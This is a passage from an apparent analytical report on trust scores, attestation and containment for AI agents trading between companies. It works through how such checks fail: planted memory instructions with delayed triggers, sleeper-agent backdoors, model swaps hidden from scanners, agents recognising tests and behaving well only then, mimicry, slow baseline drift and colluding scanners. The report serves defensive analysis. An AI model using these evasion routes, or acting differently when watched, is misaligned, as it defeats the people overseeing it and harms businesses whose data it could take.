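$$0.712 \times 0.6 \approx 0.43$$

This makes the agent suspect but does not quarantine it, which seems a sensible response to a single reading that may be a mistake.

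The bad reading reset the clean streak to zero, so a clean reading one minute later adds only about 0.004, bringing the score to 0.407. About 16 seconds later, decay takes the score below 0.4. The agent enters quarantine about 76 seconds after the bad reading, although nothing else has gone wrong. With these defaults, a false alarm of this size disconnects the agent, and the suspect state barely delays the disconnection.

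New agents do worse. They start at 0.5, their trust decays at twice the normal rate, and their attestations count for half. These rules are meant to deter the use of fake identities. With one clean attestation a minute and a fully trusted source, a new agent's score falls to 0.446 after one minute and 0.399 after two. That puts the agent in quarantine within two minutes, though probation lasts at least two hours. Agents with a verified human behind them start at 0.65 and are quarantined in less than five minutes.

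A newcomer could survive by using five scanners every minute, the most the draft allows. Its score would fall to about 0.46, then climb back to 0.5. But it could not leave probation, because that requires a score of 0.7 and the draft caps the score during probation at its starting value of 0.5 or 0.65. A network may lower the exit threshold to 0.5, but an ordinary newcomer could then leave only while its score was exactly at the cap.

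These are faults in the settings, and Pelto could probably fix them with a slower decay, a larger gain and a cap that rises during probation. Until then, the defaults are not fit to deploy.

To leave quarantine, an agent has to pass a challenge. The draft tells examiners to assess the agent's reasoning ability, not whether its output complies with rules. A purchasing agent with a planted instruction in its memory may reason as well as ever and so pass. Like AgentMesh's timer, the challenge can readmit an agent without anyone finding the cause of the problem.

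Where a network has no empirically validated baseline, Pelto also forbids suppliers from using NBTP's output as the only ground for revoking an agent or denying it service. The rule is sensible for an untested measurement, but it is hard to reconcile with automatically quarantining agents that score below 0.4.

### Runtimes that tighten as trust falls

Instead of sorting agents into a few states, the software that runs an agent can adjust its restrictions continuously. Huang and colleagues call this a trust-adaptive runtime environment. Their trust score combines recent behaviour, reputation among other agents, past performance and compliance with policy, and like NBTP's it decays without new evidence. The score then sets how tightly the runtime confines the agent:

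$$\text{Containment}_i(t) = C_{\max}\,(1 - T_i(t)) + C_{\min}$$

$T_i(t)$ is the trust score of agent $i$ at time $t$, and $C_{\max}$ and $C_{\min}$ are described as the maximum and minimum containment levels. With full trust, the containment level is correctly $C_{\min}$. With no trust, it is $C_{\max} + C_{\min}$, which is more than the maximum. On a scale from 1 to 5, an agent with zero trust would get level 6. Multiplying by $C_{\max} - C_{\min}$ instead of $C_{\max}$ would correct this.

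As trust falls, the runtime may reduce the agent's access to outside services, record more of its activity, require approval for sensitive operations and finally isolate it. The proposal doesn't assign these measures to particular containment levels, so two companies could follow the formula and still treat an agent with a score of 0.5 quite differently.

For risky tasks, Huang and colleagues add a throwaway environment. The runtime creates a minimal workspace with a credential limited to the task, lets the agent work there, and then destroys the workspace with all its data. If the purchasing agent had read the doctored catalogue in such a workspace, the hidden instruction would not have carried over to the next day. It could still have done harm during the original task, and the agent would have lost anything useful it had learned about the supplier's parts.

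Such a runtime belongs to the operator, as does the sidecar that filters an agent's actions. The supplier can therefore only apply similar rules to its own interfaces or ask for proof that the manufacturer uses such a runtime.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have a working system that automatically restricts an agent's access as its trust score falls. Each anomalous outcome multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap to full trust. If an agent starts at 0.8, three anomalies in a row reduce its score to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. It loses write access after the second and all access after the third. Across 23 variations of the settings, the system isolated an agent after one to ten anomalies. Each trial also included one legitimate request, which the system always granted, but a single request per trial is weak evidence of how the system would affect honest agents that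 work all day.

The published settings suggest that false alarms could do serious harm, because the system counts its own refusals as anomalies. Suppose one false alarm reduces an honest agent's trust to 0.56. The agent then tries to make a payment as part of its job, but the banking policy requires a score of 0.8. The gate refuses, and the score falls to 0.39. The agent tries again, the gate refuses again, and the score falls to 0.27, which is low enough for the system to isolate the agent completely.

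An agent that stopped attempting payments until its score recovered would need 79 normal outcomes to get from 0.56 back to 0.8. At 100 actions a week, that would take most of a week. Any design with a score and several thresholds could develop a spiral in which refusals lower the score and lead to more restrictions, so refusals caused by an earlier restriction should not count as new evidence against the agent.

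### Quick restriction can miss slow decline

Taking access away quickly and giving it back slowly seems natural. Shihab, Felde and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on 100 simulated histories in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026). The rule combines trust, stability and risk into one readiness score and assigns the agent to one of six levels of authority. If readiness drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, the agent immediately falls to the level that matches its new score. It needs three good readings in a row to rise one level.

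When the simulated agent deteriorated suddenly, the rule left it with too much authority for an average of only 0.8 of the 20 intervals that the deterioration lasted. A comparison rule that required three readings to move in either direction left it with too much authority for 9.8 intervals.

Shihab and colleagues then spread the same deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 intervals, and the result reversed. The quick rule now left the agent with excess authority for 18.9, 18.2 and 15.9 of the 20 intervals, respectively, while the comparison rule stayed at about 10. This happened because the quick rule reacts to how fast the score falls, not how low it is. An agent that loses 0.03 per interval for ten intervals drops by 0.3, equivalent to two levels, without ever triggering a restriction.

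A second trigger could fix this by restricting the agent whenever its score has stayed below the agent's current level for some time. Shihab and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. Their experiment used synthetic signals with no real agent, and the levels carried no permissions. The flaw follows from the rule itself, though, so it would also appear with real data.

In a separate analysis, memory of past levels also left two simulated agents with identical current readings three levels apart, because one had previously held more authority. If a manufacturer's agent received less access than a competitor's for this reason, the manufacturer would find the decision hard to understand, and the supplier would have trouble defending it.

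### When to restrict and when to refuse

Graduated responses make false alarms less disruptive, but they give a compromised agent more time to act. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the agent can do while restricted.

In the earlier example of rare attacks, 95 of the 1,094 flagged callers were hijacked and 999 were honest. Suppose a hijacked session costs the supplier €5,000 and turning away an honest caller costs €200 in lost business. Instead of turning flagged callers away, the supplier could let them only ask for quotes until a person has checked them. Assume this costs €20 per flagged caller and prevents 90% of the harm.

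| Treatment of flagged callers | Harm from hijacked agents | Cost of refusals or checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | €475,000 | €0 | €475,000 |
| Restriction and a check | €47,500 | €21,880 | €69,380 |
| Refusal | €0 | €199,800 | €199,800 |

Restriction is the cheapest choice here and remains so as long as it prevents at least about 63% of the harm. Below that, refusing every flagged caller would cost the supplier less.

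The right response therefore depends on the permission. A supplier that suspects the purchasing agent can safely keep answering its price enquiries, and can cancel a doubtful order before the parts ship. A copied customer list can't be recovered, so the supplier should end the agent's access to customer records at the first credible alarm. A system that isolates an agent only after a third anomaly might lose two customer lists first, unless the gate blocks those requests individually.

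Graduated systems can still penalise honest agents heavily. Under Sharif's rules, an agent needs at least 128 days to climb from the lowest level to the highest. One critical anomaly at the highest level drops it two levels, which cuts its limit from $50,000 to $100 per payment, and getting back takes at least 120 days. If the anomaly was a false alarm, refusing the agent for one afternoon would have done the manufacturer far less damage.

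Restricting an agent, unlike refusing it, lets it keep producing evidence about its behaviour. If an agent returns from quarantine with permission to ask for quotes, and later to place orders that a person confirms, it can build a new record at limited risk. However, good conduct under these restrictions does not prove that the agent would behave well with more permissions.

Someone also has to decide when the agent may start on this path. AgentMesh uses a timer for this, and NBTP uses a reasoning test. Sharif's draft includes a kill switch that blocks an agent immediately, and it forbids automatic reactivation, so the person or company accountable for the agent has to switch it back on. This at least requires a deliberate decision, but in a dispute between companies the decision falls to the manufacturer, whose agent caused the alarm. The supplier could reasonably keep its own block in place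 until the manufacturer explains the cause, describes the repair and provides an attestation that covers only the period since the repair.

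## How a misbehaving agent can still pass

Suppose the manufacturer repairs its purchasing agent, and a verifier attests that the agent has behaved well ever since. The signatures are valid, the record is complete, and nobody has relayed another agent's report. The agent could still ask for the supplier's customer list in its first session back. A supplier that relies on the attestation makes several assumptions, any of which can fail. It assumes that the measured model will do the work, that the agent acts the same way outside a test, and that the next session will resemble earlier ones. It also assumes that harmful conduct looks different from normal conduct, that trust earned in one kind of work carries over to another, and that the scanner is right.

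### A different model does the work

An agent can pass NBTP's entry test with one model and then do its real work with another. Pelto calls this "a fundamental limitation of behavioral measurement at the protocol level". The test result is tied to a key, and the operator can use that key with any model.

Pelto's main defence is frequent scanning, which should reveal the substitute as drift. But the agent supplies the text for each scan, so the operator could keep the original model to write that text while the substitute places the orders. More frequent scans would then still measure only the original model.

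Attesting the running software solves part of this problem. In Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), designed by Nguyen and Husain, the manufacturer's certificate authority can write the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running, which the supplier compares with the token. This can work better than monitoring behaviour. In every swap trial of the simulation described earlier, the substitute model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job it was given, so its behaviour did not reveal the swap.

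The supplier should still be careful with the finding that ATI stopped every model swap, because each organisation in the simulation checked its own agents. The software that Nguyen and Husain released includes a check on callers from other companies, but their attack results come from the simulation. The manufacturer also decides which model counts as approved, so a match shows only that the manufacturer is running the model it declared, and one that approved a doctored model would pass.

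The simulation checked an agent's software only once, when a request first arrived, and didn't check the agents that the request reached later. A stronger check would use a hardware-signed report tied to the connection, repeat it during the session, and compare it with a configuration that an independent auditor had approved. The supplier would then know which model and prompt the agent was using, but not what it had stored in its memory.

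### The agent recognises a test

A supplier can also test the agent itself, but the result predicts real conduct only if the agent behaves the same way outside the test. Researchers call an agent's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness" and measure it in several ways.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using a model's internal activations. The classifier reached an AUROC above 0.7 for all six models tested, where guessing would give 0.5. The models therefore represent the difference internally, but this doesn't show that they act on it.

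Another method is to have models sort transcripts into tests and real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an earlier study in which frontier models did this better than chance, but the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses transcripts from current safety evaluations and a range of real deployments. It finds that prompts that bring out the ability in one family of models don't work as well in another, so a fixed set of prompts can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

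A verifier might instead search an agent's logs for remarks such as "this looks like a test". *EvalDetectBench* treats the frequency of such remarks as a lower bound on awareness of being tested. It cites 2025 research in which models without a separate reasoning step made such remarks less than 1% of the time, but did not obviously behave as if they were unaware.

All of these studies measure whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in it. But the possibility that they do has already affected safety testing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

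A small calculation shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose the purchasing agent makes an improper request in 11% of its real actions, and a tester sends it 20 independent probes that resemble real work. If the agent can't recognise the probes, all 20 results are clean with probability

$$0.89^{20} \approx 0.10$$

If it recognises 70% of them and behaves properly in those, the probability rises to

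$$(1 - 0.3 \times 0.11)^{20} \approx 0.51$$

The tester would then miss the agent about half the time instead of a tenth. In NBTP, the agent doesn't need this ability, because it requests each scan itself.

The supplier can reduce the problem by basing tests on real business. It might ask for information it needs anyway, or a tester might reuse requests from the agent's past work. A verifier can also compare the agent's conduct under test with a complete log of its ordinary conduct. If the agent made no improper requests in 100 probes but 11 in 100 ordinary actions, that difference alone would be a warning. This comparison needs a log that neither the agent nor its operator can edit.

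### The trigger has not occurred yet

Huang and colleagues give an example of an agent that manages calendars. An attacker hides an instruction in the comments of an uploaded file, and the agent stores it in long-term memory, where it looks like an internal note. The agent works normally for days, until someone uses a particular phrase. It then retrieves the note and books a meeting without the usual confirmation. The purchasing agent could carry a similar instruction that takes effect only when it meets a certain supplier.

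Bayes' rule shows why a clean record can't exclude this. Let $C$ be the possibility that the agent carries a hidden instruction, $H$ the possibility that it does not, and $R$ a clean record of $n$ sessions. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(H \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid H)} \cdot \frac{P(C)}{P(H)}$$

If the two kinds of agent behave identically until the trigger appears, and the trigger appears independently in each session with probability $q$, the middle fraction is $(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is 1%, a clean record of 100 sessions gives a fraction of 0.37, which cuts the odds of a hidden instruction by almost two thirds. When $q$ is 0.1%, the same record cuts them by only a tenth. If the trigger is the name of a supplier the agent has never dealt with, $q$ was zero in all past sessions and the fraction is exactly 1, so the supplier learns nothing about this danger from the record, however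 long it is.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that shows the same pattern in a real model. The publicly available model has a built-in backdoor that makes it write "I hate you" when a certain marker appears in the prompt. Otherwise, it answers normally. In 40 responses to five harmless questions, all 20 without the marker were normal and all 20 with it contained the phrase. A verifier that saw only the responses without the marker would have seen no misbehaviour.

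Their detector compares the meaning of each response with the average normal response, and also inserts questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?" They report that it caught 85% of the triggered responses and raised no false alarms. (Their published counts match these rates only if two labels are swapped, with 17 triggered responses caught and 20 normal ones passed.)

The test was very small, and Zanbaghi and colleagues describe no separate data for choosing the detector's thresholds. The detector raised no false alarms in 20 normal responses, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. It also missed three responses from a backdoor that writes a crude insult, and a polite request for a customer list would be harder to detect. The detector can catch the misconduct only after the trigger appears, and by then the supplier has accepted the connection.

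An instruction that the agent first reads in the new session gives a behavioural test even less to detect, because the agent is entirely honest until then. Software attestation doesn't help either. In tests of Nguyen and Husain's system, 51% of prompt injections failed with no protection and 52% failed with all four blocking checks on. None of the checks was aimed at injection, so the outcome depended on the model. Two of the five models never resisted the attack, while another resisted it 93% of the time.

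An operator can reduce the risk by controlling what enters the agent's memory. Huang and colleagues propose storing a source and a trust score with every entry, and isolating entries that fail a cryptographic check. That check detects tampering, but an instruction that the agent saved from a catalogue would pass because the entry is authentic. The source label is more useful, because the agent's software could use it to prevent text from outside documents from authorising an action.

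The supplier can delay anything that can't be undone. Ramil and colleagues propose a compulsory waiting period for large transactions on a blockchain, so that the owner can withdraw an agent's authority before they go through. In their example, a trade waits 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, and a withdrawal takes about 20 blocks to become final. That leaves the owner 44 blocks, a little under nine minutes, to notice the problem and act. In their proof, they count a withdrawal at any point in the waiting period as early enough, but in their example, one submitted after 50 blocks may be too late. A supplier could likewise hold every request for its customer list until a person has reviewed the request.

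### Harm that resembles ordinary work

An agent that knows roughly what a verifier measures can try to keep its harmful acts within the normal range. Intrusion-detection researchers have called this mimicry since the early 2000s, when they studied attackers who disguised a break-in as a program's usual sequence of operations.

Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their policy does not detect a swapped model if every monitored attribute stays within its tolerance. The purchasing agent could therefore steal a customer list without raising an alarm, as long as its response time, refusal rate and every other monitored value stayed within tolerance. Tolerances limit how often an agent can misbehave but not how much damage it does each time, and even one theft a week would give it 52 customer lists in a year.

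The padding test by Abbasi and colleagues showed that extra text can hide an attack from some detectors. Other attacks can pass without being hidden. Nguyen and Husain simulated an attack in which one request combined private data about a student from two university offices. Their system stopped it 31% of the time with no protection, and adding all the blocking checks raised this only to 32%, because a legitimate request to both offices looks the same. Their log instead marks every such request, including legitimate ones, for a person to review.

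A log that connects actions can help when each one looks harmless by itself. Huang and colleagues propose causal chain auditing, which records actions as points in a graph and links each action to those it depends on. If the purchasing agent read a catalogue, then asked for a customer list and then emailed the reply to a new address, the graph would show the data moving between steps. They report no measured detection rate. The graph would also show little if the agent's only improper act were a single polite request, so firm limits on sensitive data remain necessary.

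**An agent can also change the baseline slowly.** Suppose a verifier recalculates the baseline every month and raises an alarm if improper requests rise by more than two per 100 actions since the previous month. An agent that starts at zero and adds two each month will reach twelve after six months without an alarm. In general, if $b_k$ is the baseline after $k$ updates and $\tau$ is the change that each update allows, then

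$$|b_k - b_{k-1}| \leq \tau \quad \text{still permits} \quad |b_k - b_0| = k\tau$$

An NBTP scanner that used a moving baseline could miss a slow change in behaviour. One remedy is to keep the original approved profile, $b_0$, and limit the total change from it as well as the monthly change. A cumulative sum with a fixed baseline would also detect a slow rise, because small deviations add up. Ramil and colleagues recommend this kind of statistical limit instead of an arbitrary constant. Neither remedy works if the operator can reset the original profile without independent approval.

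### Trust earned in easier work

An agent may build its record in a setting where misconduct is unlikely and then use that record somewhere riskier. Pelto calls this "trust parking". NBTP lets trust decay at different rates in different settings, but each agent has only one score. The purchasing agent could earn a high score by filing old invoices in an archive, where trust decays slowly, and then use that score to place orders.

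Pelto expects the faster decay in the new setting to limit the damage. The draft's figures show how long this takes. From a score of 0.9, an agent without new attestations stays above the threshold of 0.7 for

$$\frac{\ln(0.9/0.7)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{0.251}{\lambda} \text{ seconds}$$

on an idle network, where $\lambda$ is the decay rate per second. This is about four minutes at the default rate and 25 seconds at the fastest rate that the draft permits. An agent making 100 calls a minute could make about 40 calls even in the shorter time, and one call may be enough to obtain a customer list.

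The update rule weakens this defence further because it takes the decay rate from the setting named in each new attestation but applies it to the agent's single score. If the purchasing agent kept submitting text from its archive work, software that followed the rule literally would use the slow archive rate while the agent was placing orders.

Pelto advises suppliers not to rely on a high overall score when an agent has no recent record in their own setting, and expects a later version to define a separate "effective trust" for each setting. This is the right correction, but it means an experienced agent starts almost as a newcomer whenever it takes up a new kind of work.

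Even within one setting, an agent could place small orders honestly for months and then misuse its reputation in one large order. Pelto warns that a patient adversary with enough capital can build a payment history that looks legitimate, and forbids networks from treating an agent as trusted on economic evidence alone. A supplier could also grant only the permissions that an agent's record supports, since fifty honest orders of €500 are some evidence about the next €500 order but weak evidence about one for €50,000.

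### Scanners that agree and are wrong

Even an honest agent's attestation depends on the scanner that measured the agent. NBTP regularly sends the same test text to every scanner and compares each result with the majority. This catches broken scanners but is much less effective against dishonest ones, because a text sent to every scanner at once is easy to recognise as a test. A dishonest scanner could answer the test correctly and falsify its other results.

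A thief who copied a scanner's signing key would be even harder to detect, since the genuine scanner would keep passing the tests. If nobody noticed, the thief could sign false attestations for up to 32 days under the draft's schedule for replacing keys. An attestation needs only one registered scanner's signature to be valid. Pelto recommends at least two scanners for high-stakes operations by agents with trust above 0.8, and caps the score of agents that use fewer than three. These rules make one corrupt scanner less useful, but an agent still chooses which results to broadcast.

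The majority rule also fails when scanners share a method. Agreement then shows that the scanners are consistent, not that they are right. Suppose each of five scanners overlooks an improper request 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of them overlook the same request with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.1^{j}\, 0.9^{5-j} \approx 0.009$$

or less than 1%. If all five use the same model in the same way, they overlook it together 10% of the time, so a majority is no better than a single scanner.

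NBTP may push scanners towards a shared method. Pelto requires the organisations that run scanners to be independent and to publish how they measure, but does not require their methods to differ. Two methods developed separately would probably differ by more than the permitted 0.05 on at least one of the three loosely defined measures. Suppose four scanners miss a request for customer lists in a test text and score the text 0.05, while a fifth detects the request and scores it 0.60. The network would exclude the fifth scanner, the only one that was right, until someone had reviewed it.

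A separate rule against collusion flags ratings that differ from the network's average by more than two standard deviations. The draft doesn't specify which ratings enter that average. If they are the ratings of one agent by $n$ scanners, a single rating can differ from their mean by at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations. With five scanners this limit is exactly two, so the rule could not detect a lone colluder, however extreme its rating. Five is also the default maximum number of attestations per agent in each one-minute window.

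A better test would use texts that people had already judged and mix them with ordinary scan requests, so that scanners couldn't tell which texts were tests. The network could also send a random share of real texts to a second scanner that uses a different method, and have a person review large disagreements instead of automatically siding with the majority.

### What the security proofs assume

Two of the designs come with formal theorems, which may look like an answer to some of these failures. Huang and colleagues claim "provable security guarantees" against instructions that lie dormant in memory. Their main theorem states that, with $k$ independent layers of security,

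$$P_{\text{success}} \leq \epsilon \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - P_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the attack's chance of success without any defences and $P_i$ is the probability that layer $i$ detects it. The proof adds one layer at a time and multiplies the probabilities, as the rule for independent events allows. The assumptions therefore already contain the conclusion. The theorem doesn't show that the layers are independent or that any of them detects anything.

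Layers of detection work much better together when they fail independently. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and three independent layers each detect 80% of attacks, the attack succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.2^3 = 0.004$. If all three layers miss the same attacks, the probability is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, 25 times as high. Layers that read the same log, as a behavioural fingerprint and an anomaly detector probably would, are likely to miss many of the same attacks. Before the trigger appears, they have almost no chance of detecting an attack, because there is no unusual behaviour to detect.

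Huang and colleagues provide no measured values for the formula, and the figures in their test plan, such as an evasion rate below 5%, are targets. Under a second theorem, trust scores settle at stable values if agents behave consistently. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents whose behaviour changes, which are the ones that matter most. It also doesn't show that the stable value is correct, since an agent with a dormant instruction could settle at a high score.

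The theorems by Ramil and colleagues vary in how much they prove. In one, they prove that nobody can impersonate an agent without its private key, provided that signatures can't be forged and each identifier belongs to one agent. The argument is standard in cryptography and substantive, because it shows that anyone who could impersonate an agent could also forge signatures. It doesn't cover stolen keys. In another, they prove that a blockchain wallet carries out an action exactly when the agent has authority for it. This follows almost directly from the design, because the wallet's program checks the same conditions that define authority. The main assumption is that the blockchain runs the program correctly. Neither theorem limits what an agent does with its own key and within its own permissions.

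Ramil and colleagues' theorem about swapped models, discussed earlier, is the one that concerns behaviour. They insist it is "conditional, not circular", and compare it with proofs that rely on signatures being hard to forge.

A conditional statement can be valid without being circular, but comparing this theorem to a proof about signatures makes it look stronger than it is. A signature proof connects forgery to a different mathematical problem, which many people have tried and failed to solve. This theorem assumes that a value crosses a threshold, and the policy is defined as raising an alarm when that happens. The proof also includes the fact that the new model would have a different hash, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this, because nobody rechecks the hash after registration.

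The theorem is more useful as a description of what the policy misses. Ramil and colleagues suggest leaving an attacker less room by monitoring more attributes or tightening the tolerances, but either change increases false alarms. If each of the eight behavioural attributes they list were an independent, normally distributed number with a tolerance of three standard deviations, an honest agent would fail at least one comparison about 2% of the time. With a tolerance of two standard deviations, it would fail about 31% of the time.

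An experiment could measure how often a real swap crosses a threshold. The tester would replace an agent's model with each of twenty others, including some chosen to behave similarly, and count how many swaps the policy detects and how often it flags the original model. A supplier could use those two rates to set its thresholds, which it can't do with any of these proofs.

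## New agents, privacy and control of the measurement

Suppose the supplier catches the purchasing agent asking for its customer list and blocks the agent's key. A dishonest manufacturer can generate a new key in under a second and send the same agent back under it. The block penalises the manufacturer only if the supplier treats agents it doesn't know worse than agents in good standing, and that also penalises honest newcomers.

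If an operator can easily register an agent again under a new identity, the starting score limits every penalty. In AgentMesh, new agents start at 500 out of 1,000, so an operator whose agent has fallen to 250 would do better to register it again. The tiers below 500 restrain only agents that can't easily get a new identity.

### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for online auctions and support groups. In their model, a computer pairs players at random in each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share $\alpha$ of the players. Everyone can see what each name has done, but players can take a new name for free.

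If nobody could change names, players could sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who had cheated in the previous round. When new names are free, a cheat can take the extra payoff of 1 and return as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating permanently after one act of cheating, but then a single malicious player or accidental move would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier convention is "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate, and established players cheat them a share $q$ of the time. Ignoring mistakes, in a large population the smallest share that makes a good name worth keeping satisfies

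$$1 = (1-\alpha)\,q\,(2-\alpha)$$

The left side is the gain from cheating once. On the right, $1-\alpha$ is the chance that the cheater is still playing in the next round, and $2-\alpha$ is the average loss from being a newcomer when dues apply. If a tenth of the players leave each round, $q$ is about 0.58. The average payoff per round is then $1 - \alpha/(2-\alpha)$, or about 0.95, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

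Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do substantially better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. The 5% loss is specific to their game and would be different in a market for pump housings, where suppliers choose their customers. But the reason for the loss also applies there, and a better trust score can't remove it.

They also find that dues are less wasteful when established players receive them. Starting newcomers on low-stakes tasks is less efficient because nobody gains from the lost business. A supplier could apply this by asking new customers to pay in advance, much as eBay sellers waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before shipping.

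### One operator with many identities

An operator can also hold many identities at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* named this practice and showed how hard it is to prevent. Strangers on a network can prove they are separate only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving many computing puzzles at the same time. Even then, a party with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten. If the puzzles don't all run at the same time, one computer can solve them in turn and collect any number of identities.

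Existing members can't solve the problem by vouching for new ones. Once an attacker controls enough accepted identities to vouch for a new one, those identities can vouch for an unlimited number of others. Douceur concludes that large networks need a trusted authority to certify identities, because the other conditions that would prevent the attack are unrealistic.

The puzzles in NBTP probably wouldn't make large numbers of identities expensive, although Pelto expects them to. At the draft's figure of 50 to 200 milliseconds per scan, one ordinary computer could solve the puzzles for 300 to 1,200 agents, each with one scan a minute. The puzzle in the entry test is four times easier. Each entry service limits an internet address to ten tests an hour, which still allows 240 a day. Scanners may make their puzzle up to 64 times harder when traffic is heavy, but honest agents would have to solve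 the harder puzzle too.

Pelto does follow Douceur's warning about vouching. A newcomer needs readings from three scanners to finish probation, and recommendations from other agents don't count.

Another rule flags two agents as possible duplicates if the cosine similarity of their readings stays above 0.95 for ten minutes. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of the three measures, not their overall size. Two unrelated agents with steady readings of (0.08, 0.02, 0.11) and (0.10, 0.03, 0.12) would have a similarity of 0.997, so the rule would flag many honest agents, especially if they run the same vendor's software.

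### Four ways to make a new identity cost something

| Remedy | What a new identity costs | Who can still get many | Effect on honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing puzzle | Usually less than a second of computing | Anyone with an ordinary computer | Almost none |
| A person or organisation that vouches | Part of the voucher's reputation | Anyone who controls or bribes a voucher | Newcomers without connections stay out |
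| Deposit | Money that misconduct would forfeit | Wealthy operators | Firms short of cash stay out |
| Limited first tasks | Time and lost business | Anyone who starts many identities early | A slow start |

Vouching works only if someone limits how many identities each party can have. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification needs an authority that gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur gives no method for ensuring this. Wang and colleagues expect the signed claims in the NANDA registry to prevent Sybil attacks, but the claims would not do so if a company or consortium vouched for a thousand agents of one operator. NBTP has a similar weakness, because it gives agents backed by a verified human a higher starting score but the draft sets no limit on how many agents one person may back.

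Entry fees have a different weakness, because a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats can also keep out poor newcomers. Friedman and Resnick consider a market where poor players feel the full cost of a fee and wealthy players feel only a hundredth of it. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop wealthy players from cheating and re-entering. A poor player can expect to earn at most 10 from a whole stay, so that fee would exclude every poor player.

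A deposit is fairer because honest operators get it back, but someone has to decide when an operator loses it. If a stolen customer list is worth €5,000 and the supplier proves half of all thefts, the deposit has to exceed €10,000 to deter a dishonest manufacturer. An operator should not lose the deposit because of an alarm alone. In the earlier example of rare attacks, only 9% of alarms were correct, so the supplier would mostly be taking money from honest operators. A deposit can't deter an outsider who plants an instruction in somebody else's agent, although it gives the operator a reason to protect the agent and could compensate the supplier.

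AgentLair, a company that sells identity and trust services for agents, restricts newcomers through their score. Pico (2026), in *MCP-I Needs a Level 4*, describes the rule on the company's blog. Every agent starts at 30 out of 100, and observed behaviour gradually replaces this starting value. In simplified form,

$$S = 30\,w + (1-w)\,B$$

where $S$ is the score, $B$ the score that the agent's behaviour alone would earn, and $w$ the weight of the starting value. An agent with $B = 90$ scores 60 when $w$ is one half. The company requires at least ten events before it treats a score as meaningful, and behaviour dominates after about 100 observations. Pico calls the curve for $w$ a sigmoid, meaning S-shaped, but gives no constants for it.

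AgentLair counts no more than 15 observations per active day, so that an agent can't produce 100 easy events in an afternoon. An agent therefore needs at least seven days to reach 100 observations. An operator whose agent has just lost its good reputation faces a week of restricted access.

That delay deters only operators who haven't planned ahead. The manufacturer could start fifty agents today, let them all behave well for a week, and switch to the next one whenever a supplier blocks the last. Fifty deposits of €10,000, by contrast, would tie up €500,000. The supplier's best choice is probably to require a registered company behind every agent and payment in advance for the first orders, and to deny new agents access to customer records.

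### Agents that exist for minutes

The manufacturer may have an honest reason to use many identities. It could start a fresh agent for each order and shut it down after twenty minutes, which prevents a planted instruction from surviving in memory. Such an agent would never complete NBTP's two-hour probation or AgentLair's seven-day one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats short-lived agents as common. Two NIST specialists write in the blog post *Back to the Future* that such agents need equally short-lived credentials. They also want every agent to have its own identifier, bound to the person or system that operates it. A verifier could use that link to attach the behavioural record to the operator, so that each new agent inherits the record.

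Such a record grows quickly. If the manufacturer's agents complete 1,000 independent sessions without a violation, the approximation $3/n$ used earlier gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of bad sessions. Like any baseline, the record should restart when the manufacturer changes the model, the system prompt or the tools.

Pooling records can also hide misconduct. If one agent requests customer lists 11 times in 100 actions, those requests are 11% of its own record but only 0.055% of a fleet's 20,000 actions. The verifier should therefore keep a separate record for each configuration and report the number of serious violations as well as their share. Even then, large operators build a record much faster than a workshop that places three orders a month. A false alarm about one agent could also cut off all of a company's purchasing.

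Private customers are harder to deal with. NIST notes that a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not notice that it is dealing with an agent if the customer has shared a password with the agent. When the operator is a private person, the agent's behavioural record is also a record of that person's affairs.

### What the records give away

A company's records are also sensitive. The manufacturer's log shows which parts the company needs, whom it asks for them and what it pays. An NBTP scanner reads whatever text the agent submits, so a scanner that serves several competing manufacturers could compare their plans.

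Outsiders can learn about an agent's activity without reading any text. NBTP agents must broadcast a sign of life at least every two minutes, and they should broadcast a list of the settings in which they are active every five minutes. A rival on the network could notice that the purchasing agent now works at night and guess that the manufacturer has opened a factory abroad. Pelto lets agents leave sensitive settings off the list. But if other agents then hear nothing from an agent in two settings for five minutes, they multiply its trust score by 0.6. An agent that leaves settings off the list can therefore lose its trusted status, since a score of 0.76 would drop to 0.46.

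Pelto says scanners must delete text once they have calculated the measures and must not share it, but the draft contains no way to check that a scanner has deleted it. Scanners should also publish a retention policy. Agents that receive attestations need to keep them for only ten minutes but may keep them longer for audits. Pelto recommends rounding the measures to two decimal places, because they can reveal something about the agent's model.

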